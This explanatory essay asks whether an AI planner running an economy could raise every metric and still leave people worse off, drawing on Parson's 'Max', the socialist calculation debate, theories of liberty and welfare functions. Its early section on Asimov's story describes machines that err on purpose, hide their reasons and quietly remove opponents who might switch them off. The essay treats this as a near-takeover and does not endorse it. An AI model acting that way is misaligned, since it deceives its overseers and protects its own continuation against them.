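# The risk that a society planned by AI would score well and still be undesirable

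## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

In a planned economy, a central authority decides what to produce, how much of it, and who receives it. In a market economy, buyers and sellers make most of those decisions separately. An AI planner is an AI system that does the central authority's job, directing production, prices or the allocation of resources across a whole economy. No country has handed its economy to such a system, and most of the long debate about planning has been about whether any planner, human or artificial, could do the job.

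The claim is that even if an AI planner has benevolent goals and every indicator its designers chose goes up, the people living under it may be worse off in some way that matters, or may have lost something they had good reason to keep. For example, their society might be undesirable even if incomes rise, people live longer, and more of them tell surveys that they are satisfied.

The word "may" makes the claim a statement of possibility rather than a forecast, so some planned societies could still turn out fine. The claim would also hold if planning proved impossible, because its "if" condition would never be met. To refute it, a critic would have to show that rising indicators under a benevolent planner are enough to make a society good.

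In *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy, Edward Parson (2020) separates two old arguments against socialism. The competence argument is that state planners cannot match what markets do, and end up with shortages and waste. The liberty argument is that the state cannot control the means of production without infringing its citizens' liberty. Only the competence argument depends on the technology of the day, so faster computers and better data cannot answer the liberty argument. Parson mostly discusses competence. The claim in this report assumes that the planner is competent and concerns the objections that remain. These include the liberty argument and a doubt about whether the indicators measure the right things.

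For a machine, "meaning well" means that its designers wanted people's lives to go better and wrote that aim down as best they could, and that the system pursues what they wrote, with no hidden goal of its own. This separates the scenario from the better-known fears about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks readers to imagine advanced AI as a country of geniuses that appears overnight. He lists the worries that a security adviser should then have, including that the country is hostile and might take over the world, or that a dictator might use it to do so. Neither happens in the planner scenario. A government gave the planner its authority and nobody wishes anybody harm, so a test for secret hostility would find nothing.

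### Where the scenario comes from

The idea appeared as early as 1950, in Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict." The story takes place in 2052, when four great computers, the Machines, run the economies of the world's four Regions. Unemployment, shortages and war have ended. People follow the Machines' instructions because they are good, though no law requires it. Then small errors appear. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and output drops at a mercury mine in Spain. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, were involved in each case. He suspects them of ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and wants to outlaw the Society.

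The robot psychologist Susan Calvin offers Byerley another explanation: the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Their governing rule forbids them to let humanity come to harm, and losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else. They are therefore removing their opponents from positions of influence, as gently as they can. The Machine never warns one opponent, Rama Vrasayana, about a more efficient competitor. He loses his iodine plant to it and becomes an engineer there on lower pay. Disobeying the Machines achieves nothing, because they predict it and adjust their instructions. When Byerley had asked a Machine to account for one error, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks the truth would make people unhappy, which the Machines cannot permit. She says that humanity might be best off in a pastoral society or under a rigid caste system, and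 that if so, the Machines will lead people to it, preferably without telling them.

Byerley is horrified to think that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that humanity never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood.

That is a serious reply, because calling a society undesirable requires comparing it with something, and the societies people live in now are not especially free either. Parson points out that firms in market economies are run in an authoritarian way, and that workers submit to their managers largely because they need the income. A planned economy that made unemployment bearable would free them from some of that pressure. The planner's critics therefore have to compare it with real alternatives, which might be worse on some points. But the story is closer to a takeover than its mild tone suggests.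 The Machines wish nobody ill, but they hide what they are doing and remove the people who might switch them off.

Parson explores the idea outside fiction, in a thought experiment about an AI named Max that has unlimited computing power and remains under human control. Parson works through what "running the economy" would involve, in designs that range from production quotas to taxes and subsidies on ordinary market prices. Parson began undecided about whether Max would be good for people and concluded that it could be good or bad, depending on details of its design. One danger is that a system that adjusts prices to correct for pollution could drift, through a few small additions, into rewarding conformity, piety or obedience to whoever is in office.

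Amodei makes a passing suggestion in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about how well things might go. The essay considers a future in which AI does nearly everything so well and so cheaply that people can no longer earn a living by working. AI systems might then run a capitalist economy among themselves and "give out resources" to humans, based on their own judgment of what makes sense to reward, which would ultimately derive from human values. Amodei mentions this as one of several possibilities, including a large universal basic income, and warns that all of them have plenty of potential problems.

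Amodei's essay does not argue for AI planning. He is somewhat skeptical that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", which is how a planner could gather and process enough information to do what market prices do. He also thinks governments neither will nor should turn their economic policy over to an AI, even if it could solve the problem. The essay is friendlier to "AI finance ministers and central bankers" who would adjust a few important policies in poor countries, provided the countries' self-determination is respected. Still, Boaz Barak, in *All Watched Over* (2026), finds the idea of AI systems handing out resources rather close to benevolent dictatorship. His concern has some merit, because a person whose income depends on what AI systems reward has a strong reason to become whatever they reward, however generous the payments are.

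### Three versions of the claim

An AI planner cannot pursue "a good society" as such. It needs numbers. A metric is a quantity that somebody actually records, such as GDP, life expectancy or a satisfaction score. Many metrics serve as proxies, which means that they stand in for something people value but find hard to measure. Life expectancy is a proxy for health, and an imperfect one, since it counts a year in bed the same as a year of hiking. The objective function is the formula whose value the planner tries to make as large as possible. A crude one might look like this:

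score = (a × income) + (b × life expectancy) + (c × reported satisfaction)

The weights a, b and c determine how much of one thing the planner will give up to get more of another. Friendship, quiet and the survival of a local language have no term in the formula, so they count only to the extent that they affect one of the three numbers.

In the mismeasurement version of the claim, the society scores well but is undesirable because the score measures welfare inaccurately. Suppose the planner finds that people in scattered villages would be richer and healthier in a few well-run cities, and gives them incentives to move. Incomes and life expectancy rise, but the villagers lose neighbours they had known for forty years. A survey of life satisfaction may not detect this loss, especially if people judge their own lives by comparison with others who have lost the same thing. A better score would,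 at least in principle, correct the planner's mistake about welfare.

In the lost-choice version, a planned society can be undesirable even if its score is accurate and rises only when people really are better off, because the planner may be making decisions that people used to make for themselves, such as where to work and live, even if it makes them well. Parson refuses to give Max this kind of control over what people consume, partly because a planner needs to watch free choices to learn what people want, and partly because such choices are too close to basic liberties. Parson worries that people who gave up such choices, even for convenience, might not be able to flourish, and rules out compulsory job assignments on similar grounds. If an AI could predict everyone's preferences perfectly, it would no longer need to watch people choose, and only the moral reason would remain.

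An economist might object that lost choice is just another case of mismeasurement. If people value choosing, a score that ignores choice is inaccurate and should include a term for it. Whether this works depends on what "welfare" means. If it covers everything a person has reason to want, the objection is true by definition. But many people use the word more narrowly, for how healthy, comfortable and enjoyable a life is, and they can consistently say that people have a right to run their own lives even when they run them badly. A planner with a term for liberty in its score would also trade away one person's choices whenever the gain to everyone else was large enough. People who think of liberty as a right usually mean to rule out such trades.

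In the self-government version, people keep a wide choice of jobs, goods and places to live, but they lose authority over the system as a whole. They cannot change the objective function, dismiss the planner, or decide together to be somewhat poorer in order to pursue an aim that the objective function leaves out. Most people in Asimov's story are in this position, working and shopping much as they please while the Machines decide whether civilization will be urban or pastoral. A higher score would not answer this complaint, because the complaint is about who chooses what the score measures.

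A person can accept one version of the claim and reject the others. Someone who thinks only welfare ultimately matters has reason to fear mismeasurement, but will regard the loss of choice or self-government as a harm only when it makes people's lives worse.

### Three senses of liberty

The lost-choice and self-government versions of the claim both appeal to liberty. Philosophers use that word for several different things, and one case is enough to show how they differ.

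A woman wants to leave a good job as a laboratory technician to open a bakery. The AI planner has data on every bakery in the region and makes a sound forecast that hers would fail within two years. Her income would drop, the hours would be bad for her health, and the ovens would be more useful somewhere else. On every metric, staying in her job is the better choice.

If the planner forbids her bakery, she loses liberty in the sense of non-interference, the absence of obstacles that others put in the way of one's choices. A good forecast might justify the obstacle, but she would still face it. In a market, a bank can also stand in her way by refusing her a loan, but she can then try another bank or her uncle. The refusal of a planner with authority over the whole economy is final. Amodei faces a larger form of the same problem with people who turn down the benefits of AI. The people least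 able to make good decisions may refuse the tools that would help them decide better, and he still does not think it right to coerce them.

A defender of the planner might say it could give a would-be baker an oven at home and free afternoons. Amodei, after all, observes that people enjoy many activities that produce no economic value, and he doubts that meaning comes mainly from paid work. That would be plenty for some would-be bakers, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to run a shop and find out whether strangers will pay for her bread.

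Suppose instead that the planner lets her open the bakery and leaves it alone. It could still close the bakery tomorrow, on any ground its calculations turned up, and she would have nobody to appeal to. By the standard of non-interference she is free, because nothing obstructs her. But she lacks non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. She is in the position of a servant whose master happens to be kind. She may start guessing what the planner favours and run the sort of shop it is unlikely to close, but she lacks non-domination even if the thought never crosses her mind.

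A legislature could take away the planner's discretion by letting anyone open a business, allowing the planner to close one only on published grounds, and having a court enforce these rules. The baker would then face no obstacle, and no one could create one at will. But suppose no citizen could change these rules or the objective function behind them. She and her neighbours might come to want special protection for small shops, a town that grows more slowly, or no AI planner at all, and no vote could bring this about. Self-determination is the power of people, individually and together, to set their own aims and change their institutions. The baker has a fair amount of individual self-determination, since she chose to bake and is baking, but she and her neighbours lack the collective part.

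In a democracy, a citizen who dislikes a rule can try to persuade others, and enough of them together can change it. She has lost that ability, because the fixed rules would stay the same even if she persuaded everyone in the country. The loss matters even though most people never try to rewrite a constitution and a single vote almost never decides an election. Self-determination doesn't guarantee the other liberties, though. A town that votes to ban new bakeries is governing itself, but it is also interfering with her.

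## How an AI planner would run an economy, and whether it could

An AI planner could direct an economy by telling a baker how many loaves to bake, by setting the price of her bread, or by leaving both decisions to her and taxing her flour. Parson works through a design for each. Max has unlimited computing power, so it can solve any problem that somebody can state precisely, but it still has to obtain the data. Goods are still scarce and people still work. Consumers decide how to spend their money, and managers still run what happens inside firms.

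### Quantities, prices and taxes

Quantity Max works like an old Soviet planning office with a far better computer. It sets how much timber and glue a furniture factory receives and on which day, and how many chairs the factory must deliver, when and where. This requires information on what every firm can make from which inputs. Because the computing is perfect, planned supplies match planned needs, and no factory waits for timber that the plan left out. Shoppers choose among the finished goods, and managers run their own factories.

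Parson rejects this design because factory managers know things that Max doesn't and have interests of their own. This makes it hard to get them to act for Max, which economists call an agency problem. A manager can meet her quota with thinner wood, keep some of the timber, or tip the varnish into a river. Max could tighten its instructions until she had nothing left to decide, but then there would be no point in having a manager, and few people would want the job. Replacing her with a separate AI system might only create another agency problem, since that system could favour its own firm over Max's wider goal. More computing power doesn't help with these problems. Parson also thinks Quantity Max would violate liberty unacceptably, because it compels firms to produce and trade and might have to compel people to work.

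The design also wastes information. Shoppers see prices, but nothing earlier in the supply chain has a price, so a factory gets no simple signal that timber has become scarce and that plastic could replace it.

Price Max announces a price for everything, including timber, chairs and an hour of a carpenter's work, and lets firms and workers respond as they like. A manager who finds a less wasteful way to cut boards keeps some of the profit, which brings her interests closer to Max's. Max still has to suppress black markets, because people who can trade at other prices can ignore the ones Max sets.

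To set prices that avoid shortages and surpluses, Price Max must know how abundant each resource is, what else people could do with it, which technologies exist and what consumers want. Parson considers data the weakest part of the thought experiment. Even if Max could collect it all, much of its work would be finding the prices that a competitive market would have produced anyway. Parson compares this to the character in a Borges story who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

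Under Pigovian Max, the design Parson prefers, buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max then adds a tax or a subsidy. A Pigovian tax makes a price reflect an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. Buyers would see the adjustment on a phone or a shelf label before they commit. Max doesn't order anyone to make, buy or sell anything, and Parson would provisionally let workers and employers settle wages without Max.

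Suppose a farmer wants a tonne of fertilizer that would add $620 to the value of her crop. The supplier can make and deliver it for $400, and they agree on $500. But rain will wash some of the fertilizer into a river, where it will do $150 of damage to fisheries and drinking water, so Max adds a tax of $150. The farmer would now pay $650, which is more than the fertilizer is worth to her, so she asks for a lower price. If the supplier agrees to $435, she pays $585 including the tax, and each of them gains $35 from the sale. The sale then goes ahead, and it should, because the fertilizer adds $220 more to the value of the crop than it costs to supply, which is $70 more than the damage it does.

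A second farmer has better soil and would gain only $500 from the same tonne. The tax prevents this sale, which would earn him and the supplier at most $100 between them and cause $150 of damage.

Max needed to know only the damage, not what the fertilizer was worth to either farmer, because the farmers decided for themselves whether each sale was worthwhile. But if Max wrongly put the damage at $250, it would block the first sale too, and society would lose the $70. To get the number right, Max has to know how fertilizer moves through soil and water and how much people care about the result. Economists now estimate how much people care from surveys and from people's behaviour. Parson calls these methods quite crude but is confident that Max could improve on them, since at worst it could copy them.

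Pigovian Max needs more data than this example suggests. It has to look for cases where the seller knows something the buyer doesn't, so it has to examine the deal between them after all. People who expect Max to adjust their prices might also bargain less carefully, or rig the price they first announce. Parson suggests that Max would sometimes have to calculate its own price as a check, and for those sales it would need much of the same data as Price Max.

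### What its defenders hope to gain

The best argument for such a planner is that it could fix market failures while keeping most of what markets do well. Governments already tax petrol and subsidize schools, but with only a few broad rates. Max could charge for the damage a load of fertilizer does on a particular field, and revise the charge when scientists learned more. Parson expects it to correct the prices of fossil fuels and water, and the pay of teachers, nurses and social workers, whose work benefits many people who never pay for it.

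Max could also target monopoly profits. Firms have many ways to shut out competitors, and when a regulator bans one, they soon find another. Parson would have Max take the excess profit, which is easier to see than the methods used to earn it. A firm that gains nothing from keeping rivals out has little reason to try. Where a single supplier is cheapest, as with water pipes, Max would allow the monopoly and hold down its prices. Inventors could receive a prize, or a bonus each time somebody used their work, instead of the temporary monopoly that patents now give them.

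After the tax, the first farmer and the supplier still had $70 of gain to share. Max could steer more of it to the poorer of the two or take some as public revenue. A tax taken only from the gain would not prevent any sales, unlike ordinary taxes, which prevent some that both sides wanted. To levy it, Max would have to know the most the farmer would pay and the least the supplier would accept, which is far more intrusive than knowing what fertilizer does to a river.

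Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that plans like Parson's ignore the role of property, prices and profit in generating information. That seems hasty as a criticism of Pigovian Max, under which firms keep their property and markets form the initial prices, but the point about profit is stronger. A firm with a successful new product may earn enormous returns for a few years, and these can look the same in its accounts whether they are monopoly profits or the reward for a gamble that nine other firms lost. Parson concedes that the line between the two depends on how risky the business was. If Max drew it in the wrong place, fewer people would take such risks, and nobody would know which products had gone uninvented as a result.

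### The socialist calculation debate

The debate over whether planning could work is older than the electronic computer. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises replied to Otto Neurath, who had proposed running an economy without money prices. Mises argued that a planner who owned all the factories, land and machines would have no way of knowing what they were worth. A planner choosing between copper and steel pipes, for example, can learn from engineers that both will carry water, but the better choice depends on what else people could do with the copper. In a market, rival owners bid for the copper, and the price shows what other bidders would give up to have it. If the state owns everything, nobody bids, and the planner can't tell whether it is wasting copper.

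The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would only have to watch its warehouses. It would lower the price of copper, for example, if stocks were growing, and raise it if they were running out. Price Max descends from this proposal, although Lange left wages and the prices of consumer goods to the market. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, recounts that the economist Robert Heilbroner remembered a feeling in those years that Lange had decisively won. In 1990, as communism was collapsing in Eastern Europe, Heilbroner wrote in the *New Yorker* that Mises had been right.

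The Soviet record is strong evidence against planning by quota, and so against Quantity Max. It is weaker evidence against Lange's rule, which Soviet planners did not follow, and weaker still against a planner that can recalculate every price each minute.

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection is harder to answer with a better computer. He argued that the facts a planner needs are never "given" to a single mind, because they are scattered among millions of people. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* quotes his examples of a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows about opportunities that will soon be gone. Their information would be useless by the time they reported it to a planning office. Other knowledge is tacit, which means that people have it but can't put it into words, as when a baker feels that dough is ready.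 Prices let people use what others know without learning it themselves. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on the other side of the world use less tin without hearing about the mine.

In his last reply, published after his death, Lange argued that computers had settled the matter. He proposed to put the economy's equations on a machine and "obtain the solution in less than a second", and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Others tried to build such a system. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, and Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* reports that the CIA set up a special task force in response. In the early 1970s Chile tried to manage its economy from a control room in Santiago, until Pinochet's coup ended the project. Parson counts the Chilean experiment as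 one of two that showed some promise before they were ended for political reasons, so it is poor evidence for either side.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell took up Lange's case with a more detailed scheme. Computers would calculate the labour needed to make each product, including its parts. Shops would charge whatever price sold all their stock, and if a product sold for more than its labour cost, planners would order more of it. In a line that appears in P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process*, they wrote that planners need "the right measures and incentives" as well as hardware, so that people have a reason to supply accurate information. This is close to Parson's worry about managers.

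The spread of AI has brought planning newer defenders. Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2018 that AI controlled by the market would enrich a small oligopoly. He thought a planned economy might finally work if AI allocated resources by analysing big data and society shared the wealth fairly. In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, complained that nearly everyone expects AI to bring a more intense capitalism. In the extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he suggests that AI could instead serve a socialist planned economy of a kind that "was never remotely realistic — until now."

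Sandbu goes further than Lange. His column proposes that AI could do without any price information by predicting, better than prices could, who wants what and who can produce it at what cost. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* quotes this idea to attack it. It also objects to Sandbu's suggestion that AI learn from the prices of vast numbers of transactions, arguing that those transactions will never take place once AI allocates the resources.

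This objection is strong against a planner that replaces every market but weak against Parson's designs. People still shop in all of them, so Max can keep learning what they want. Quantity Max and Price Max would lose the prices Mises cared about, which are those for machines, materials and parts, but Pigovian Max would keep those too.

Electricity markets show how much a central computer can do when others supply the information. In much of the United States, as Streetwise Professor describes, power companies submit offers and buyers submit bids, which can vary by location and over periods as short as five minutes. An operator enters them into an optimization program that determines which plants will run. This is central direction, and it handles a complicated industry that changes by the minute. But the program relies on offers from companies that know their own plants and stand to lose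 money if they get the numbers wrong. It also allocates a single, uniform product, and would have a much harder time with products as varied as shoes and nursing care.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Another objection is that some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until people compete. Better data collection might eventually solve the problem of scattered knowledge, but not this one. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that Lange and his successors mistook the problem for one of computing with data. On their account, the knowledge that matters depends on its context and emerges only when people exchange property, so a faster computer would not help because the data it needs would not exist yet.

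*AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from the Dutch pension investor APG, points out that consumers weren't asking for an iPhone in 2006, and that their demand became visible only after Apple had taken the risk of making one. Most such bets fail. An AI planner could make bets too, but it would have to decide which ideas to try, which to give more money and when to give up. In a market, millions of firms, investors and customers make those decisions separately.

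In Parson's proposal, Max could suggest products to firms, adjust prices slightly to favour new ones, and respond to what sold. Parson expects this to produce modest improvements, more like new fashions than new technologies, and would give Max a research programme if society wanted more. So discovery seems possible under a planner, but it is less clear that a single planner would back enough ideas that it expected to fail. An inventor whom one investor turns down can try forty others and needs only one to say yes. A planner could imitate this by funding many independent panels with different tastes, but it would have to tolerate a lot of spending that looked wasteful by its own forecasts.

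Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the view that advances in computing are irrelevant, and they seem right. A planner with sensors in every warehouse can know things that no Soviet official could. But it may still be unable to learn some things. Karadimas (2023) argues that people's preferences do not always follow standard measures such as the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year lived in illness as less than a year lived in health. Perhaps only the people in a particular situation know which trade-offs they would accept, and Karadimas doubts that large datasets and AI can solve this problem.

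The AI company Thinking Machines also cited Hayek in July 2026, arguing that central planning fails because workers privately hold the knowledge needed for production, "not because of insufficient intelligence." It added that anyone who tries to gather this knowledge for a centralized intelligence faces the same challenge. DBx (2026), an economics blogger who quotes the company with approval, thinks AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

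### Whether AI can carry local knowledge to the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) suggest that Hayek's premise may be going out of date. They treat the location of knowledge as something technology can change, and model the consequences.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés in a chain. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. How hard she tries depends partly on what she would have left if she fell out with headquarters. She could carry on alone if she owned the ovens, but not if headquarters did. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each of them the average of what they add across all the orders in which they could have joined the business.

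Two quantities decide who should own the ovens. The first, λ, is the factor by which joint direction of both cafés multiplies the return on effort, so that λ = 1 means no benefit from coordination. The other, α, is the share of her return that a manager could still get without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for a little more effort is proportional to:

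- λ/6 if headquarters owns the ovens
- 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her own

Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. If she could get 20 percent of the return alone, coordination must raise the return on effort by more than 60 percent. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the ovens, so central ownership is sometimes better even below that threshold.

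This assumes that headquarters can use the ovens without the manager. Hayek would say it can't, because it doesn't know what she knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this by assuming each oven is worthless without the local knowledge that goes with it. If that knowledge can't leave the manager's head, owning the ovens adds nothing to headquarters' incentives and weakens hers, so she should own them. But if AI can extract the knowledge from sales records, sensors and transcripts, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and the gains from coordination are again a reason for it to do so.

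Headquarters must also be able to keep track of everything. With N cafés, of which it can process only K, and with managers who are all alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is still 20 percent. If headquarters can follow only 20 of the cafés, coordination must multiply the return on effort by about six to meet this condition. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, coordination needs to multiply it by only about 1.2.

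Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of the market rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. These cases show that computers can help move decisions from shops to head office. But Walmart plans inside a market, where it can look up the price of a lorry and will lose customers if a rival plans better. An economy-wide planner would have neither market prices nor competitors to guide it unless, like Pigovian Max, it left the market running.

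In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI can move tacit knowledge but questions which way it would move. He points out that in a café chain, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply management, while many local decisions already follow a manual. AI could give a café owner the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company, and she might then leave the chain. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms.

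Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect centralization to work better where coordination matters a great deal and managers can do little alone. The disagreement is therefore largely about the facts of each industry. Railways and power grids gain a lot from joint direction, while hairdressers probably don't. The model gives little reason to expect centralization to work best in every industry, as a planner with authority over the whole economy would need.

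### A plan with a market inside it

An old result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who developed linear programming as a way to plan production, suggests that plans and prices are less opposed than both sides of the debate tend to assume. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies the result to an economy in which machines do all the work, including the management.

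The planner has a list of goods and a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods and makes others. It chooses how fast to run every process, and it can't use more of anything than nature and the other processes supply. It aims to maximize the total value of what consumers receive, at the prices they are willing to pay. Goods that consumers never buy, such as engines that go straight into cars, have no consumer price. Kantorovich showed that no small change could improve the plan if and only if there is a set of "shadow prices" for those goods at which every process in use exactly breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

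For example, an economy might have 100 tonnes of steel, which consumers don't buy directly. One tonne makes a bicycle that sells for $300, and two tonnes make a stove that sells for $500. A tonne of steel therefore brings in $300 if used for bicycles and $250 if used for stoves, so the planner makes only bicycles. The shadow price of steel is then $300 a tonne. Bicycles break even at that price, but a stove would lose $100 because it uses $600 of steel. If the planner makes so many bicycles that their price falls to $250, the shadow price of steel also falls to $250, stoves break even, and it becomes worth making some. Independent firms competing for the steel would arrive at the same prices and output.

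A planner that calculates correctly will therefore produce prices for steel and engines, even if it was not designed to and nobody owns the steel. This answers part of Mises's argument but not Hayek's, because the planner began with a complete table of what every process uses and makes, and Hayek denied that anyone could have one. McAllester's result also describes a plan that is already in place, in a simplified economy with fixed production methods. It does not show how to find the plan or how to update it when somebody invents a better stove.

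The result is also only as good as the goal the planner is given. McAllester likens purchases to votes on what the economy should make, and notes that the rich get more votes than the poor. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. Things that nobody sells, such as a clean river, have no consumer price, so even the best possible plan will treat them as worth nothing unless somebody adds them to the problem.

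### What the dispute means for the claim

If the sceptics are right about all of Parson's designs, an AI planner would produce shortages and shoddy goods, and people could reject it without needing a theory of liberty. Its score would never be high enough to mislead anyone. Quantity Max seems likely to fail in this way as long as people run the firms. Whether Price Max would fail too is an open question. Pigovian Max is much harder to dismiss as impossible, because it relies on markets for most of what Hayek thought only markets could supply.

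A planner could also succeed only in part, which might be harder to notice than failure. Steel production and freight leave good records, but there is almost no record of how a night nurse calms a frightened patient. If that knowledge never reaches the planner, the score probably won't reflect it either. The planner could then run the railways very well, make nursing homes worse, and still get a record score.

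Even if planning works, someone still has to decide what it should aim for. The farmer and her supplier could settle the price of fertilizer between themselves, but the $150 for damage to the river came from outside their bargain. If Max had valued the damage at $50, the second farmer would have bought his tonne too. At $500, neither farmer would have bought any. The fertilizer market would clear at any of these values, but the river and the farms would look quite different.

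## Turning human welfare into a number the planner can maximise

To calculate the $150 charge for the polluted river, somebody had to decide what counted as damage, how much people minded it, and how to add up the losses of a fisherman and a family that drinks the water. An AI planner for a whole economy needs decisions like these on nearly everything people care about.

Parson thinks Max might not need a complete account of welfare if it only corrected prices and then divided the remaining gain from each sale by a fixed rule, such as half to the buyer and half to the seller. But to leave more of the gain with a poor farmer than with a rich one, Max needs a social welfare function, a rule that combines the welfare of many people into one number.

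Defenders of markets can often avoid turning welfare into a number because they rely on a weaker standard. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) restates a theorem that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that markets are complete and people would always like a little more of something. The theorem does not address how wealth is distributed. An economy in which one family owns almost everything can be Pareto efficient, since helping anyone else would make that family worse off.

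### Measuring one person's welfare

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. If a woman buys tea when coffee costs the same, she presumably prefers tea. To draw conclusions about welfare, economists must also assume that people are better off when they get what they want. Parson calls this assumption a powerful foundation for liberal states, because it is generally better to assume that people know what is good for them than that someone else does. But the assumption is plainly false in many cases. People take addictive drugs, save too little for retirement and neglect their friends, and many businesses make money from such lapses.

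Choices can misrepresent welfare even when people choose wisely. A rich man may offer $50 for a medicine and a poor man $5, though both need it equally. A woman who takes a night shift shows only that she preferred it to her other options, which may all have been bad. AI assistants add a newer problem. *Post-AGI Economies* points out that delegation separates the chooser from the person whose welfare is at stake. If an assistant orders a family's groceries, the sales records reflect the family's tastes only as well as the assistant understood them.

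Parson would therefore have Max work from people's considered interests. Everyone would have a personal AI assistant, a "Mini-Max", which would ask about their hopes and regrets and pass on only what Max needed to set prices. Max might then let a drinker buy another drink but charge him more for it, and put the extra money towards his future health care or retirement. But when a man says he wants to stop drinking and then orders a whisky, Max has to decide whether his words or his order better reflect his interests, and his purchases can't show which. A planner with this power could treat any choice that lowered its score as a lapse. Parson recognises this danger and insists that the drinker must still decide for himself what a good life is.

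Another method is to ask people how satisfied they are, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10. This captures things that nobody buys, such as a happy marriage, and it doesn't give the rich more weight. But two people who are equally satisfied may choose different numbers. People also adapt to hardship, so someone who has lived with back pain for ten years may give the same answer as a healthy neighbour, and a planner guided by the answers would see no reason to pay for treatment. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has made this objection for decades, arguing that people with little hope of a better life often learn to want less.

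A planner could instead check people's lives against a list of goods, such as health, education, safety and friendship. The United Nations does something like this in its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. A list that included freedom from pain would count the bad back. However, somebody has to write the list and set the weights, and the result will be wrong for people who want something else. A monk who gave up his income would get a low score even if he wouldn't trade his life for another. Sen declined to fix one list for everybody and thought public discussion should decide what a list includes.

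Using all three methods would help, because it would expose conflicts such as a patient who reports high satisfaction but can't climb the stairs. Somebody would still have to decide whether to believe the report. The monk and the patient both look content and score badly on the list, yet it seems right to believe the monk's report and doubt the patient's.

### Combining many people's welfare

Suppose the planner sets these problems aside and measures welfare by income. A standard social welfare function is then:

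W = sum of c^(1−e) / (1−e)

Here c is one person's income, the sum covers everyone, and e determines how strongly the planner avoids inequality. At e = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the planner uses the natural logarithm of c instead. In a society of two people, policy A might give them incomes of 10 and 40, in thousands of dollars, and policy B might give them 20 and 22.

| e | W under policy A (10, 40) | W under policy B (20, 22) | Better policy |
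|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 42 | A |
| 0.5 | 18.97 | 18.33 | A |
| 1 | 5.99 | 6.09 | B |

At e = 0 the planner adds up incomes and prefers A, because its total is 8 higher. At e = 1 an extra dollar counts four times as much for someone on 10 as for someone on 40, and the planner prefers B. The ranking changes at about e = 0.8. At e = 2 the extra dollar would count sixteen times as much for the poorer person, and at very high values of e almost only the lowest income matters.

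The choice of e may be partly a question of fact. A dollar probably does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, and researchers can try to find out how much more. But two people who agreed on the answer could still disagree about whether society should give the worst-off extra priority, and they would not be able to settle that by measurement.

W also leaves out a good deal even when everyone accepts the value of e. It doesn't depend on who has which income, so it would stay the same if the two people under policy A swapped incomes. A planner could ruin one family and enrich another without changing its score. W also doesn't depend on whether people earned their incomes in jobs they chose or in jobs the planner assigned.

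### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A planner might try to avoid these judgments by asking people to rank the options and combining the rankings. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose between a hospital, a railway and a tax cut. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the railway, then the tax cut, then the hospital. Cleo prefers the tax cut, then the hospital, then the railway. Two of the three prefer the hospital to the railway, two prefer the railway to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the hospital. Every option loses to another, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking that the planner could turn into a number to maximise.

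The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers the hospital to the railway, the social ranking should place the hospital higher. The social order of the hospital and the railway should depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of the tax cut. And no single person should determine the social ranking regardless of what everyone else wants. Arrow showed that no such rule exists when there are three or more options.

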